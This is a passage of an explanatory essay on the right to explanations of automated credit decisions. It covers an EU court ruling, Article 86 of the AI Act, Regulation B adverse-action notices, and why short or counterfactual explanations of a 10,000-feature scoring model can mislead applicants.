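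The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

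Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person whom a decision significantly affects the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* confirms that credit scoring is on the list. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

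The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify credit scores and similar systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027. On a plain reading, Article 86 is already in force, though applicants probably cannot make much use of it against a lender until those rules start.

Some applicants may never be able to, because the Act will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that critics worry this encourages companies to release risky systems early. These applicants would still have their rights under the data protection rules.

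### A truthful notice about 10,000 features

In the harder case, the lender has 10,000 small reasons but can list only four in the notice. The commentary on Regulation B suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed.

For a typical defaulter, the four most damaging features would each be about 3.6 standard deviations from the average. Together they would account for about 14 of the 200 points in her total. Without them she would still score 186, and the lender would still refuse her. A typical repayer's four worst features would also contribute about 14 points, but his total would be −200. The lender could therefore send a list of faults just as bad to almost anyone it accepts.

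A lender could instead give a counterfactual explanation, telling the applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. This is close to what the EU court had in mind. But the smallest change that would bring a typical defaulter down to the threshold is 0.02 standard deviations on each of the 10,000 features, and listing those changes in a notice would not help the applicant.

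A short counterfactual is possible for someone just over the threshold. If her total is 5, a change of a little more than 1.25 standard deviations on any four features would be enough. But only about one refused applicant in 200 is that close, and there are more than 400 trillion sets of four to choose from. Barocas and colleagues worry that this kind of choice gives lenders power, since they could pick the reasons that suit them. A lender that disclosed more and more of the possible reasons would eventually reveal its model and how to game it.

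Barocas and colleagues also show that short explanations rest on assumptions that may fail even for ordinary features. One assumption is that a person can act to change one feature without affecting others. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with 5,000 dollars more income. She finds a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise instead, a smaller increase might have been enough, because her length of employment would have grown in the meantime.

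The lender's advice also assumes that features can be compared by looking only at how they vary in its data, and that following the advice won't affect other parts of the applicant's life. It assumes too that the model will stay the same until she applies again, and that a change that helps will never start to hurt if she takes it further. There is no reason to expect any of this from a model that uses pen pressure and commas, and a lender that retrains its model every few months could make its advice out of date.

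Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to legal requirements for explanations on more general grounds. They argue that an explanation from a second algorithm often fails to reveal the actual reasons, guide what people do next, or support judgements such as blame. They would rather have lawmakers choose openly between a model that people can read and an opaque one that may be more accurate. Their criticism does not quite fit the lender's sum, because the four features on the notice did count by exactly the amounts stated. The notice misleads because the other 9,996 features determined the outcome.

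An honest notice would have to tell the applicant that thousands of details of her application, taken together, resemble those of people who did not repay, that no small group of them made the difference, and that the lender does not know why they predict default. She could not use or dispute any of this. The notice might also be unlawful, because Regulation B does not allow a lender to say only that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The list of four reasons would look much more like what the regulation requires, although it would be less truthful.
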